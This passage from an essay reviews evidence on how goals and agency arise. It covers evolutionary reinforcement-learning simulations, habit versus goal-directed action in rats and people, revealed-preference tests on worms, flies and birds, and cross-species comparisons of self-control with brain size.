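Under the standard conditions, the weight on eating became clearly positive in all five runs. Since mutation alone could just as easily have made it negative, this is good evidence that selection kept food rewarding across generations. The weight on seeing predators was much less consistent. In some runs most prey came to dislike the sight of predators, but in two runs most came to like it. In those two, they also strongly liked the sight of other prey, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that grouping may have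 replaced individual escape as a defence.

The motives could also diverge within one population. About halfway through one run, the prey split into two lineages. One formed larger groups and mostly found predators attractive, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The two lineages coexisted for millions of steps before the more solitary one became more numerous. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a general reason to expect motives to shift. When creatures learn and evolve together, each one's fitness depends on what the others do, so the reward that best serves fitness keeps changing.

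Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with fixed pits, each of which took 10 units of energy from any animal that touched it. In all five runs where the population survived, the animals evolved to find the sight of pits rewarding. Food tended to collect around the pits, and an animal that foraged well could survive falling in several times. Someone who saw only the inherited weights might conclude that the animals' goal was to reach pits, but the liking for pits spread because it led animals to food.

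Even a taste for food did not always evolve. When the researchers gave predators larger mouths, which made hunting easier, the predators' average weight on eating became negative. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint kept the prey from running out, and in one run greedy predators went extinct after the prey population collapsed. But critics' objection to Wynne-Edwards also applies to this explanation. A greedy predator among restrained ones would eat more than its neighbours and could leave more offspring, even if its descendants eventually starved. Perhaps predators with large mouths also caught enough prey by accident that a taste for hunting mattered less.

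A similar conflict arose in Ackley and Littman's world. *Artificial Evolution*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, recounts how Ackley edited the genes of evolved creatures so that they could exploit resources they had overlooked. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were smaller and always close to dying out. This is an anecdote about one simulation, but it suggests that improving individuals' goals need not make a lineage last longer.

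### Purposeful behaviour with no place for a goal

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures, called animats, that evolved in a world where blocks fell diagonally, one at a time. An animat's fitness was the number of small blocks it caught plus the number of large blocks it avoided. It had no evaluation network and no inherited rewards. It had two sensors, two motors and up to four other elements, each of which could only be on or off. These parts were unconnected in the first generation, and the connections evolved through mutation and selection.

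After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 populations had produced animats that never made a mistake. Describing these animats as trying to catch small blocks perfectly predicts their behavior, so they pass Dennett's test. Albantakis nevertheless denies that they have goals of their own, and attributes the goal to the scientist who wrote the scoring rule.

Albantakis compares two animats that did equally well with different wiring. In one, signals ran only from the sensors towards the motors. In the other, two inner elements also affected each other. She uses integrated information theory, which measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another, to argue that only the second animat contains a unit that exists separately from its surroundings. On this theory, nothing in the first could have a goal, because it contains no such unit. Even the second is far too simple to have one, with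 at most three mechanisms that could distinguish one state of affairs from another.

Readers who don't accept integrated information theory can ignore the difference between the two brains, but they have other reasons to doubt that the animats had goals in a demanding sense. In a similar task, the inner states of larger animats carried only about 0.6 bits of information about the world beyond what their sensors were showing. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds carries 1 bit. The animats also couldn't learn. They adjusted to where a block fell, but if small blocks had become poisonous, they would have kept catching them until selection changed their descendants' wiring.

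About half of the populations that performed the task perfectly had wiring that looped back on itself. When the task was harder and needed more memory, animats evolved more integrated brains. This suggests that a demanding environment can favour richer internal organisation, but it doesn't show that the organisation includes a goal.

### What the designers built in

In the simulations where researchers could read off an evolved goal, they had already designed the part of the agent that would hold it. Kanagawa and Doya's prey used a standard learning algorithm from AI research, and selection only set four numbers in a formula. The prey could evolve a liking for predators but not for open space, because the formula had no term for open space. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network was more flexible, but they had still decided that each creature would have one and that the network's scores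 would control learning.

Goals were also stable within a lifetime by design, because neither the evaluation network nor the four weights could change after birth. These experiments therefore give no evidence that selection favours animals that keep the same goals as they age. They can only show how goals change across generations, and over that span goals related to food were fairly stable while many others were not.

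Van Hateren (2015), in *Extensive fitness and human cooperation*, builds even more into the model. Each organism has an internal estimate of its own fitness and varies its behaviour a lot when the estimate is low and little when it is high, so it leaves bad circumstances quickly and lingers in good ones. Van Hateren calls this genuine goal-directedness, and reports that populations with the mechanism outcompete populations whose variability is fixed. Selection should also favour accurate estimates, but the theory assumes that the estimate is already close enough to real fitness to be useful.

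All this weakens the simulations as evidence that selection produces goals unaided. Still, evolution must have produced systems that learn from reward at least once, because many real animals have them and nobody supplied them. The simulations support the narrower claim that once creatures learn from inherited rewards, selection usually makes food rewarding and adjusts other rewards to circumstances. They don't show how likely such learning is to evolve.

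The animats are closer to a test of that, but the falling-block task never required them to learn or to value anything. A better experiment would start with brains that have as little built in, in a world where foods often become worthless within a creature's lifetime, as the food from the lever did for the rats. If the creatures evolved to stop working for a food as soon as they found it had gone bad, selection would have produced a goal without anyone designing a place for it in the brain.

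## Experiments on whether animals pursue outcomes and choose consistently

A rat can learn within its lifetime that a food has gone bad, unlike the animats in the falling-block task. Psychologists use this ability to test whether a rat presses a lever to get the food.

### Making the food unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever, while the other arrived whatever they did. After the rats had eaten one of the foods, the experimenters injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill, and they came to dislike that food. For some rats it was the food they had earned, and for others it was the free food. The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. Those that disliked the earned food pressed less than those that disliked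 the free food.

Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so the rats could not learn by trial and error that pressing now brought food they disliked. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food makes them ill. The rats that disliked the free food were a fair comparison because they had been ill too, and later tests confirmed that their aversion was about as strong.

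The rats' pressing therefore depended on what they expected to get from it, which makes the food a goal. But though the rats pressed less, any presses that remained may have had another cause.

### When the same press becomes a habit

According to the standard theory, long practice turns lever pressing into a habit by linking the sight of the lever to the press, so seeing the lever can trigger a press without the rat expecting food. The food no longer influences what a rat with this habit does, but an observer who measured only persistence would mistake the habit for an especially stable goal.

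A review by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, describes good evidence that goal-directed and habitual actions come from two different processes. When researchers disable one part of a rodent's dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, its actions become habitual. When they disable a neighbouring part, habitual actions depend on their outcomes again. In another experiment, mice made essentially the same lever press for the same pellet in two settings. They could press in a goal-directed way where food depended on the number of presses, and habitually where it depended on the passage of time. Rewards that depend on time produce habits sooner, perhaps because pressing faster then brings hardly any extra food.

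It is less clear that long training is enough to turn an action into a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, another review, points to many studies in which actions still depended on their outcomes after extensive training. Watson and colleagues add that habits do not emerge in animals that have learned two actions for two different foods. Experimenters usually infer a habit from the lack of a difference, but they would also find no difference if the rat were confused or if they had tested too few rats.

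The evidence from people is weaker still. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, people who had practised for three days kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people who had practised for one day slowed down. Three later studies failed to find this effect of longer training. In one, about two thirds of participants responded about equally for both snacks after eating one to excess. The researchers took this to mean that habits form within a day.

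Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings during the test, so some may have kept earning snacks for later. The researchers repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of snacks so that one outcome could change from a gain to a loss. Practising for three days instead of one again made no difference, but this time most people adjusted their behaviour. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instruction that the outcome was now a loss. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports a similar result from three experiments that changed the link between action and reward instead of the reward's value. People who had practised for three days slowed down as much as people with less practice.

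These results suggest that habit replaces goal-directed action in rats and people less readily than the standard theory implies, at least when they have time to think or more than one thing to do. People clearly do act from habit outside the laboratory. For example, someone who sets out for the dry cleaner's may drive to work instead, but they usually notice the mistake and turn round.

### The wasp and the cricket

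Many writers treat insects as the opposite case, most often citing the digger wasp *Sphex*. A female paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the burrow, then comes out and pulls it in. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while a wasp was inside. She found it, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre did this forty times, and she never skipped the inspection. Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but turns out to be a routine.

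Fabre also tried the trick on another colony, where the wasps gave up the inspection after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. The popular story leaves this out. Wasps in a further group kept repeating the inspection, as the first had. The philosopher Fred Keijzer, who traced the story's history, concluded that the evidence is much more ambiguous than the story suggests.

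Even Fabre's wasp did more than run through a fixed sequence. When Fabre moved the cricket, she looked for it and brought it back, so she was steering towards an outcome despite disturbance. But she checked the burrow again each time, even though she had just done so. Repeating that check may well be worthwhile in nature, where a parasite could enter an unguarded burrow and the cricket wouldn't be moved forty times in a row, as it was in Fabre's experiment.

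Fabre moved the food but didn't spoil it, so his experiment can't show whether the wasp's goal was to feed her young. In a test like the one on rats, researchers would make crickets useless to the young and check whether she stopped bringing them. But she seals the burrow and leaves before her young have eaten, so she could never find out that the crickets were useless. The function of her behaviour is to feed her young, but her goal, if she has one, is probably more immediate, such as getting a cricket into a hole.

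### A test with apples and oranges

Animals' choices can also reveal something about their goals. The simplest check looks for circular preferences among three options. Economists have a stricter test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which uses choices made at different prices.

Suppose Ana has $8 to spend on fruit each day. On Monday apples are $1 and oranges $2, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed.

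| Ana's basket | Price on Monday | Price on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples and 3 oranges, bought on Monday | $8 | $7 |
| 3 apples and 2 oranges, bought on Tuesday | $7 | $8 |

On Monday, Ana could have bought Tuesday's basket and had a dollar left for another apple. She bought Monday's basket instead, so she seems to prefer it. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and another orange, so she also seems to prefer Tuesday's. If she always prefers more fruit, the two purchases can't both maximize the same utility function.

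With more days, the contradiction may run through a chain of purchases. One basket is revealed to be at least as good as another if Ana bought it when the other cost no more. Her purchases violate GARP if each basket in a chain is revealed to be at least as good as the next, but she bought the last one when the first was strictly cheaper. Her purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function fits them.

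Economists can also measure how serious a violation is with Afriat's efficiency index. They shrink the budgets on paper until the contradiction disappears. Ana's contradiction disappears when each $8 budget becomes $7, so she scores 7/8, or 0.875. A score of 1 means perfect consistency.

Now suppose that Ana always spends half her money on each fruit. She buys 4 apples and 2 oranges on Monday, and 2 apples and 4 oranges on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost $10 on the other day, more than the $8 she spent, so her choices don't contradict each other. Ana could follow this rule without ever having tasted either fruit, and her choices would still satisfy GARP at any prices, because the rule always picks the basket with the highest product of apples and oranges that she could afford.

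### A worm with 302 neurons

*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) reports this test on a microscopic worm with 302 neurons. A clamp held each worm by the middle at the border between two streams of liquid. One stream carried bacteria that worms grow fast on, and the other carried lower-quality bacteria. The worm could swing its head between the streams, and the researchers used electrodes to count the contractions of its throat, which they call pumps.

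Pumps took the place of money. Doubling a food's density gave the worm twice as much from each pump, which halved the food's price. The researchers tested 203 worms on seven combinations of densities, and 104 of the worms had spent a day with both foods beforehand. Each worm was given only one combination, for 12 minutes, so that it would not become full and change its preferences.

When the two foods were equally dense, worms spent more than half their pumps on the better one, and experience strengthened this preference. When the better food was dilute enough, they spent most of their pumps on the worse one. The average choices did not violate GARP in either the experienced worms or the others.

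Passing the test with seven budgets is weak evidence of consistent choice, because a chooser that picked a random share for each budget would pass 87 per cent of the time. Katzen and colleagues therefore turned to a standard set of 11 budgets, on which a random chooser would pass only 6 per cent of the time. Without testing worms on these budgets, they fitted a curve to the worms' earlier choices and used it to estimate that worms would pass with a probability of at least 98 per cent.

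Each worm made only one choice, so no single worm could have contradicted itself either. The result is about group averages, which hide inconsistency. If every worm had divided its pumps at random, each group's average would have been near one half, and the worms would have looked much like Ana when she divides her money equally. There is better evidence that the worms were weighing something: they shifted towards whichever food began to yield more per pump, and experience changed how far they shifted.

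The preferences were at least partly learned. Newly hatched worms show no preference between these two foods, but develop one over about a day as they move in and out of patches. Researchers have also reversed worms' food preferences by pairing the less preferred food with cocaine or methamphetamine. This fits Robson's picture, in which animals inherit values and learn behaviour. Across generations, worms probably share whatever makes good food rewarding, rather than a taste for a particular bacterium.

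### Worms and slime moulds that break the rules

The same species can have inconsistent preferences between smells. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish with a different attractive chemical on each side. They compared 28 options, including different doses of the same chemical and a neutral liquid. In more than 85 per cent of comparisons, the worms favoured whichever option attracted them more on its own. But at certain doses they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

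A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose a third of the worms rank three smells A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To check for this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most of them now chose diacetyl, so they had not been a minority with a different ranking.

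The researchers traced the worms' circular preferences to the way one smell affects the response to another. When they filled the dish with a moderate background of diacetyl, worms that normally approach trimethylthiazole moved away from it. A background of trimethylthiazole had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl. The researchers recorded from the worms' sensory neurons and found a likely reason. With diacetyl in the background, trimethylthiazole increased activity in a pair of neurons that make the worm turn, which it did not do on its own. The worms also broke the rule that adding an option should not change the choice between the others. The gull's circular preferences bring it more food at the rock pools, but nothing suggests that the worms' choices do the same.

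However, of the 243 sets of three different chemicals that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3 per cent were fully circular. The two worm studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Worms are mostly consistent about smells, and the exceptions arise where one smell interferes with another.

Slime moulds, which have no neurons, show a similar mixture. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell that creeps towards food and avoids light. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman gave it options that differed in food quality and brightness. When it chose between two options at a time, its preferences formed a consistent ranking. But when they added a third, inferior option, it favoured one of the original two more strongly.

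*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (Rivalan, Winter and Nachev, 2017) notes that, with one exception, researchers had found such violations only where options differed in more than one respect, such as amount and delay. In its own experiments, mice chose between water dispensers that differed only in drop size or only in how often they delivered a drop. The mice chose consistently, and adding a worse dispenser did not change their preference between the better two. An animal only has to tell more from less when options differ in one respect, but when they differ in two it has to trade one against the other, and how it does so may depend on which other options are available. Such trade-offs don't always lead to violations, since Katzen's worms had to weigh quality against density and still chose consistently.

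### Consistent mating in the dark

Male fruit flies choose mates very consistently. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) let each male choose between females from two of ten inbred lines, and tested all 45 pairs of lines. Ten lines form 120 sets of three, and a set is transitive if its preferences don't form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If a coin toss decided each pair, about 75 per cent of the sets would be transitive, because two of the eight possible results for three lines are circular. The actual figure was 95 per cent in both the first experiment and a repeat, and 99 per cent with males of another strain.

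The flies needed little information to choose consistently. Males in the dark made perfectly transitive choices, and so did blind mutants. Males that could neither see nor detect certain chemicals on the females were the only ones that mated too rarely for the researchers to measure a preference.

Each male chose only once, so this is consistency in a group, as in the study of bacterial foods. The results may also not be entirely the males' choice, because females of some lines accept males sooner than females of other lines do. If a male courted both females and mated with whichever accepted first, the results would be transitive even if he had no preference, because they would follow the order of how quickly females of each line accept. When the researchers corrected for females' willingness to mate, the share of transitive sets fell to 88 per cent, which is still more than chance would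 produce. They also gave males a choice between decapitated females, which can't respond, and in four of five comparisons the males tended to spend more time near the female from the line that had been more attractive when alive. The males therefore seem to have preferences, but these explain only part of the pattern.

Males also tended to mate with the females that would produce more offspring, if one very fertile but unattractive line is excluded. But this link disappeared after correcting for the females' willingness to mate. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how the females behave, and the males need not have offspring as a goal.

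### Starlings, hunger and useless information

An animal may seem inconsistent only because its needs have changed. Experimenters can easily overlook such changes, because an animal has to learn about the options by trying them, and some options are more filling than others.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports an experiment in which starlings could choose between a larger amount of food after a longer wait and a smaller amount after a shorter one. They also encountered a third option, worse than both, which came in two versions, one providing more food over a session than the other. In one group of six birds, the preference for the larger, later meal tended to be stronger with the leaner version, as if the inferior option had changed how they valued the other two. When the experimenters gave another six birds extra food to make up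 the difference, the effect disappeared. The experimenters also produced the effect without a third option, by changing how much the birds ate.

These groups are small, and the effect in the first one could have been chance (*p* = 0.06), so its absence from the second is weak evidence for the explanation. But the timing also supports it. In the first group, the preference for the larger meal grew faster during sessions with the leaner option, as expected if hunger was building up.

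Starlings sometimes choose an option that gives them less food, which hunger can't explain. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered starlings two options, each with a wait of 10 seconds. One produced food 20 per cent of the time, and a signal told the bird at once whether food was coming. The other produced food 50 per cent of the time but gave no such signal. The birds couldn't use the information, yet they chose the informative option 99.9 per cent of the time. They kept choosing it when its chance of food fell to 10 per cent, and so lost four fifths of the food they could have had.

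When the birds could choose between the signals themselves, they strongly preferred the one that meant certain food, so they had not misunderstood them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the birds were following a rule that works in the wild, where a predator can give up a chase once it knows that the prey will escape. A bird that could leave after learning that no food was coming would wait 10 seconds only one time in five. It would wait an average of 2 seconds per attempt and get one meal for every 10 seconds of waiting, compared with one for every 20 seconds from the other option. In the laboratory, the bird had to sit through every wait, so the informative option produced only one meal every 50 seconds.

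This explanation also fits their finding that the preference disappeared when the information came just before the food would have arrived. But the calculation leaves out the time spent finding the next prey. If that time is included, the informative option is better only when new prey turns up within about 3 seconds. The explanation therefore also requires birds to ignore search time when choosing between two options, which Vasconcelos and colleagues assume.

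These starlings chose consistently, taking the option that gave less food almost every time. Their behaviour fits a utility function that puts a high value on learning early whether food is coming, but it doesn't fit the goal of getting as much food as possible.

### Monkeys that ignore an extra bite

GARP assumes that an animal prefers more of a good thing to less. Capuchin monkeys, which have far larger brains than worms or flies, don't always choose that way. In *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, D’Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025) let 12 capuchins choose between a favourite food alone and the same food with a less preferred one added. As a group, the monkeys preferred the larger meal. But when the added food was one they ranked low and choices were 10 seconds apart, eight of the 12 showed no clear preference.

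The monkeys nearly always ate the extra food when it was offered alone, so they did not dislike it. They also preferred two pieces of the same food to one, so they could tell the amounts apart. Time seems to be part of the explanation. When the wait between choices was 30 seconds, only five monkeys showed no preference, perhaps because time spent chewing a less appealing food matters less when nothing better is about to arrive. As with habits, though, the evidence for the effect is a failure to find a difference. Each monkey made about 60 of these choices in each condition, so a weak preference could have gone undetected.

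Each monkey made hundreds of choices and had many chances to be inconsistent, while each worm in the bacteria experiment made one. The tests also used different options and rules, so the results don't show that worms are more rational than monkeys. But if consistency depended mainly on intelligence, we would expect worms, slime moulds and flies in the dark to be less consistent than they are.

### Consistent choice without a goal

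Worms can trade effort against food. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) used an antibiotic to make bacteria grow into long filaments, which are just as nutritious but take more work to swallow. They put normal bacteria in one arm of a small T-shaped maze and long ones in the other. At equal densities, about 55 worms ended up with the normal bacteria for every 45 with the long ones. When the long bacteria were one and a half times as dense, the worms showed no preference. When the long bacteria were twice as dense, more worms ended up with those.

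In economic terms, the extra effort reduces the value of the long bacteria to two thirds. The researchers used this figure to predict other pairs of densities that worms should value equally, and in two new tests the worms showed no significant preference. Each worm seems to multiply the amount of long bacteria by two thirds before comparing it with the other food.

The worms probably don't compare the two foods or picture either one. When the researchers added a poison that stopped worms from leaving the first patch they reached, the preference for normal bacteria disappeared, so the worms were not choosing between the foods as they approached. Without the poison, they left patches of long bacteria sooner. Leaving more readily when eating goes badly is enough to make a worm spend more of its time where eating goes well.

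The mechanism in the GARP experiment seems to have been almost as simple. Worms pumped at nearly the same rate in both streams, so what they ate depended mainly on how long they kept their heads in each. A worm bends its head further towards the side where an attractive smell gets stronger. If experience makes the worm more sensitive to the smell of the better food, its head will spend more time on that side. Katzen and colleagues therefore claim only that worms behave as if they were maximising utility, and say that passing GARP does not show that a chooser reasons. It also does not show that the chooser represents an outcome, because a worm may correct its position many times a minute without anything in its nervous system that represents food.

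Consistency is a poor measure of agency, because it would rank a worm level with a careful human shopper. Outcome devaluation gets closer to what people mean by a goal, but it can only compare species that can learn the task. Its standard form requires an action that the animal has learned to perform for a reward, and Millet and colleagues say that worms can't learn anything like lever-pressing. Worms can learn to avoid a smell that has come to signal the absence of food, but a model-free learner could do that too.

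## Comparisons of self-control and brain size across species

A worm with 302 neurons can pass an economist's test of consistent choice, so evidence that agency grows with intelligence has to come from other measures. Biologists have mostly used self-control, which here means holding back an immediate response to get a better result, and compared it with brain size. Tomasello's theory gives a reason to expect species with larger brains to show more self-control.

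### Tomasello's four stages

Tomasello argues that because evolution could not prepare organisms for every situation, some evolved to pursue goals, decide how to pursue them and check whether their actions were working. Spinuzzi (2023), in *Reading :: The Evolution of Agency*, summarises what each of Tomasello's stages adds. Early vertebrates could pursue a goal flexibly even in new circumstances, but decided only whether to act. Early mammals could imagine several courses of action and compare the likely outcomes before moving. Early apes also had some understanding of why things happen and why others act as they do. Early humans could form a goal with a partner, and protest if the partner behaved badly.

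*Evolution of agency m tomasello*, a set of notes on Tomasello's book, lists some of the behaviour behind these stages. Rats hesitate and look back and forth before choosing, which Tomasello takes as a sign that they are comparing imagined actions. When one end of a balance beam tilted down, chimpanzees inferred that the cup on that end held a banana. Tomasello also thinks apes can notice when they lack information and work out how to get it, so they supervise their decisions as well as their actions.

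Extinct animals can't be tested, so Tomasello combines fossil evidence with living species that represent them: lizards for early vertebrates, squirrels for early mammals and chimpanzees for early apes. According to Emptywheel's *Free will agency and evolution* (2023), he uses the worm *C. elegans* as an example of an animal with no agency.

Living species may be misleading stand-ins for ancestors. *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking* objects that a chimpanzee is not a "time machine", because its lineage has had at least six million years to change since it separated from ours. Rosslenbroich and colleagues see no reason to start an account of agency with reptiles, since many fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. Even the worm has a little agency, because it corrects its position as it feeds.

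Tomasello's stages also make agency rise with intelligence partly by definition, since an animal can't reach the apes' stage without reasoning about causes. But one part of agency, inhibition, is easier to test separately. Inhibition is the ability to suppress a tempting response, and it is among the executive functions that Tomasello attributes to mammals. Experimenters can score it in many species and see whether it rises with brain size.

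### Thirty-six species and two tasks

In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds, including 23 primate species. They used two tasks, though not every species did both.

In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube through one of its open ends. The experimenter then substitutes a transparent tube, so the animal can see the food directly in front of it. The animal passes a trial if it goes around to an open end and fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. Each animal had ten trials.

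In the A-not-B task, the animal finds food under cup A three times in a row. The experimenter then puts food under A again but moves it to another cup while the animal watches. The animal has one attempt and passes only if it searches the new cup.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. It accounted for between 43 and 60 per cent of the variation among species in cylinder scores and in a combined score for the 23 species that did both tasks. Among primates, it accounted for between 55 and 68 per cent. Relative brain size, which is how large a brain is for an animal of that weight, was a much weaker predictor, accounting for only 3 per cent of the variation in combined scores across all species and between 18 and 30 per cent among primates. A gorilla's brain has about seven times the volume of a capuchin monkey's, but the capuchin's is larger in proportion to its body.

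Different researchers who tested the same species at different sites got similar scores, with a correlation of 0.95 across five species on the cylinder task. Primate species with high scores also tended to have more field reports of tool use, new solutions to problems and deception, even after MacLean and colleagues adjusted for how much each species had been studied. The tasks therefore probably measure something that matters outside the laboratory.

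In the A-not-B task, Asian elephants had the lowest score despite having the largest brains in the sample, and the link between score and brain volume across all species was strong only when the researchers excluded them. Among non-primates, species with larger brains had higher cylinder scores, but brain volume had no clear link with A-not-B scores, even without the elephants. That last comparison included only eight species, so the researchers could have missed a moderate link.

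Among primates, larger brains and more varied diets both predicted better performance. Together they accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in combined scores, with diet having the larger independent effect. A varied diet may have favoured animals that could suppress old habits and try something new. It may also have supplied the energy that a large brain needs, in which case selection for something other than self-control could have enlarged the brain.

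### Birds with small brains

Only seven of the 36 species were birds. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to another 25 individual birds, all from the crow genus. The table compares these birds' scores with some of the scores from MacLean and colleagues.

| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Cylinder trials passed (%) |
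|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100 |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100 |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97 |
| Capuchin monkey | 67 | 96 |
| Coyote | 85 | 95 |
| Gorilla | 490 | 94 |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92 |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 | 80 |
| Grey wolf | 127 | 77 |

Jackdaws outscored gorillas despite having about a hundredth of their brain volume. Brain volume still predicted scores among the ten bird species for which Kabadayi and colleagues had data. Chappell (2016) concludes in *Bird brains* that absolute brain size influences performance within a taxonomic group but can't explain the differences between groups.

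Chappell suggests that the number of neurons may explain those differences better. Birds' neurons are small and tightly packed, and the brains of songbirds and parrots contain about twice as many as primate brains of similar size. This explanation would preserve the idea that a more powerful brain brings more self-control. It also implies that parrots should do as well as crows, because parrots' brains are at least as large and have a similar density of neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals.

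In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) tested 38 parrots of four species on the cylinder task. The parrots passed an average of only 45 per cent of trials, with species averages ranging from 33 per cent for blue-headed macaws to 59 per cent for great green macaws. Either the number of neurons doesn't predict inhibition in parrots, or the cylinder task doesn't measure inhibition well.

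There is some evidence for the second explanation. The great green macaws were almost perfect from about the sixth trial, so their average score partly reflects how fast they learned. Parrots also like to explore objects with their beaks, and every time a great green macaw touched the tube in the last five trials, it touched a part away from the food. When the researchers counted only touches towards the food as failures, this species' score rose to 77 per cent. But the African grey parrots and blue-headed macaws mostly reached straight for the food, so their scores hardly changed. Those birds were all about a year old and may not have fully developed the ability to hold back.

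Experience can matter as much as species. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, caught wild great tits and put an empty transparent cylinder in some of their cages two days before training began. These birds later passed 80 per cent of trials, while birds that had lived with a flat transparent wall, or with no transparent object at all, passed 61 per cent. A great tit's brain is roughly a thousandth the volume of a chimpanzee's. Song sparrows, whose brains are about twice as large as great tits', passed only 26.5 per cent in the earlier experiment. Nobody can tell how much of the gap between the two species comes from different experience with transparent objects.

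### Eight cats and four cylinders

The size of the cylinder can also change a species' ranking. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, tested eight pet cats on each of four transparent cylinders. The cats passed 99 per cent of trials with a large glass cylinder, 98 per cent with a large plastic one, 84 per cent with a small glass one and 74 per cent with a small plastic one. They did better than gorillas with the large glass cylinder but worse than wolves with the small plastic one. The difference between large and small cylinders was unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between glass and plastic could have been.

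A cat could put its head into the large cylinders and take the food with its mouth, but it had to use a paw with the small ones. The food was also closer to the wall in the small cylinders. In further experiments with seven of the cats, both the size of the opening and the distance to the food affected performance. When food touched a flat transparent barrier, the cats passed 63 per cent of trials with a short barrier and 47 per cent with a long one. When it was at least 4.5 centimetres behind the barrier, they passed more than 95 per cent.

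MacLean and colleagues found close agreement between sites, but that doesn't remove this problem. A tube that is awkward for a species' paws or beak will be awkward at every site, so the species will score consistently low for reasons that have little to do with its brain. Still, to explain the whole pattern among primates, the tubes would have to be steadily less awkward for species with larger brains, which seems unlikely.

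### Whether the tasks measure self-control

The psychologist Michael Beran thinks the cylinder and A-not-B tasks don't measure self-control. In *The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015), he sets three conditions for a test of self-control. The animal must know of at least two options it can obtain, it must prefer one of them if all else is equal, and the preferred one must involve a longer wait or more effort. A child who can have one marshmallow now or two later faces such a choice. An animal that reaches for the wall of the cylinder gets nothing sooner, so it isn't giving in to a smaller reward. Beran says the cylinder task measures behavioural inhibition, and he considers self-control one demanding form of it.

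Animals that do well on one kind of test can do badly on the other, so the dispute is about more than a word. Capuchins passed 96 per cent of cylinder trials. But when they could choose between a smaller reward and a larger one that built up piece by piece until they started eating, they often chose the larger one and then ate before it had reached the size of the smaller one. Chimpanzees were better at waiting. Parrots show the opposite pattern. They did poorly with the cylinder, but Kabadayi and colleagues noted in 2017 that they tolerate longer delays for a better reward than most other species tested.

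Beran prefers a comparison by Jeffrey Stevens of how long 13 primate species would wait for a larger reward. Waiting time rose with a combination of body mass, absolute brain size, lifespan and home range, but neither relative brain size nor group size predicted it. This is consistent with a link between intelligence and self-control, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that small animals benefit less from waiting because they use energy quickly and don't live long. A marmoset that takes a smaller reward sooner may therefore be choosing as well as a chimpanzee that waits for a larger one.

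The same doubt applies to MacLean and colleagues' main result. Large animals tend to have large brains, and brain size relative to body size predicted almost nothing across the full set of species. Much of the predictive power of absolute brain volume must therefore come from the part that varies with body size. Larger brains may still be the cause, because they may contain more neurons and more specialised regions, but these data can't easily separate that explanation from others involving large bodies.

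### One ability or several

In *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) asked whether the tasks researchers label as inhibition measure the same ability. They reanalysed an experiment in which seven primate species did five such tasks. If all five measured the same ability, species that did well on one should have done well on the others.

The tasks formed two groups instead. One contained the A-not-B task and a test of how long an animal would wait for a larger reward. The other contained three tasks in which the animal had to get food despite an obstacle or a misleading position. In one of these, food lies on a shelf behind one of two swing doors. Pushing the nearer door knocks the food off the shelf, so the animal has to reach through the other. Dunbar and Shultz think that success here depends more on understanding causes than on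 restraint, and that the cylinder task belongs in the same category.

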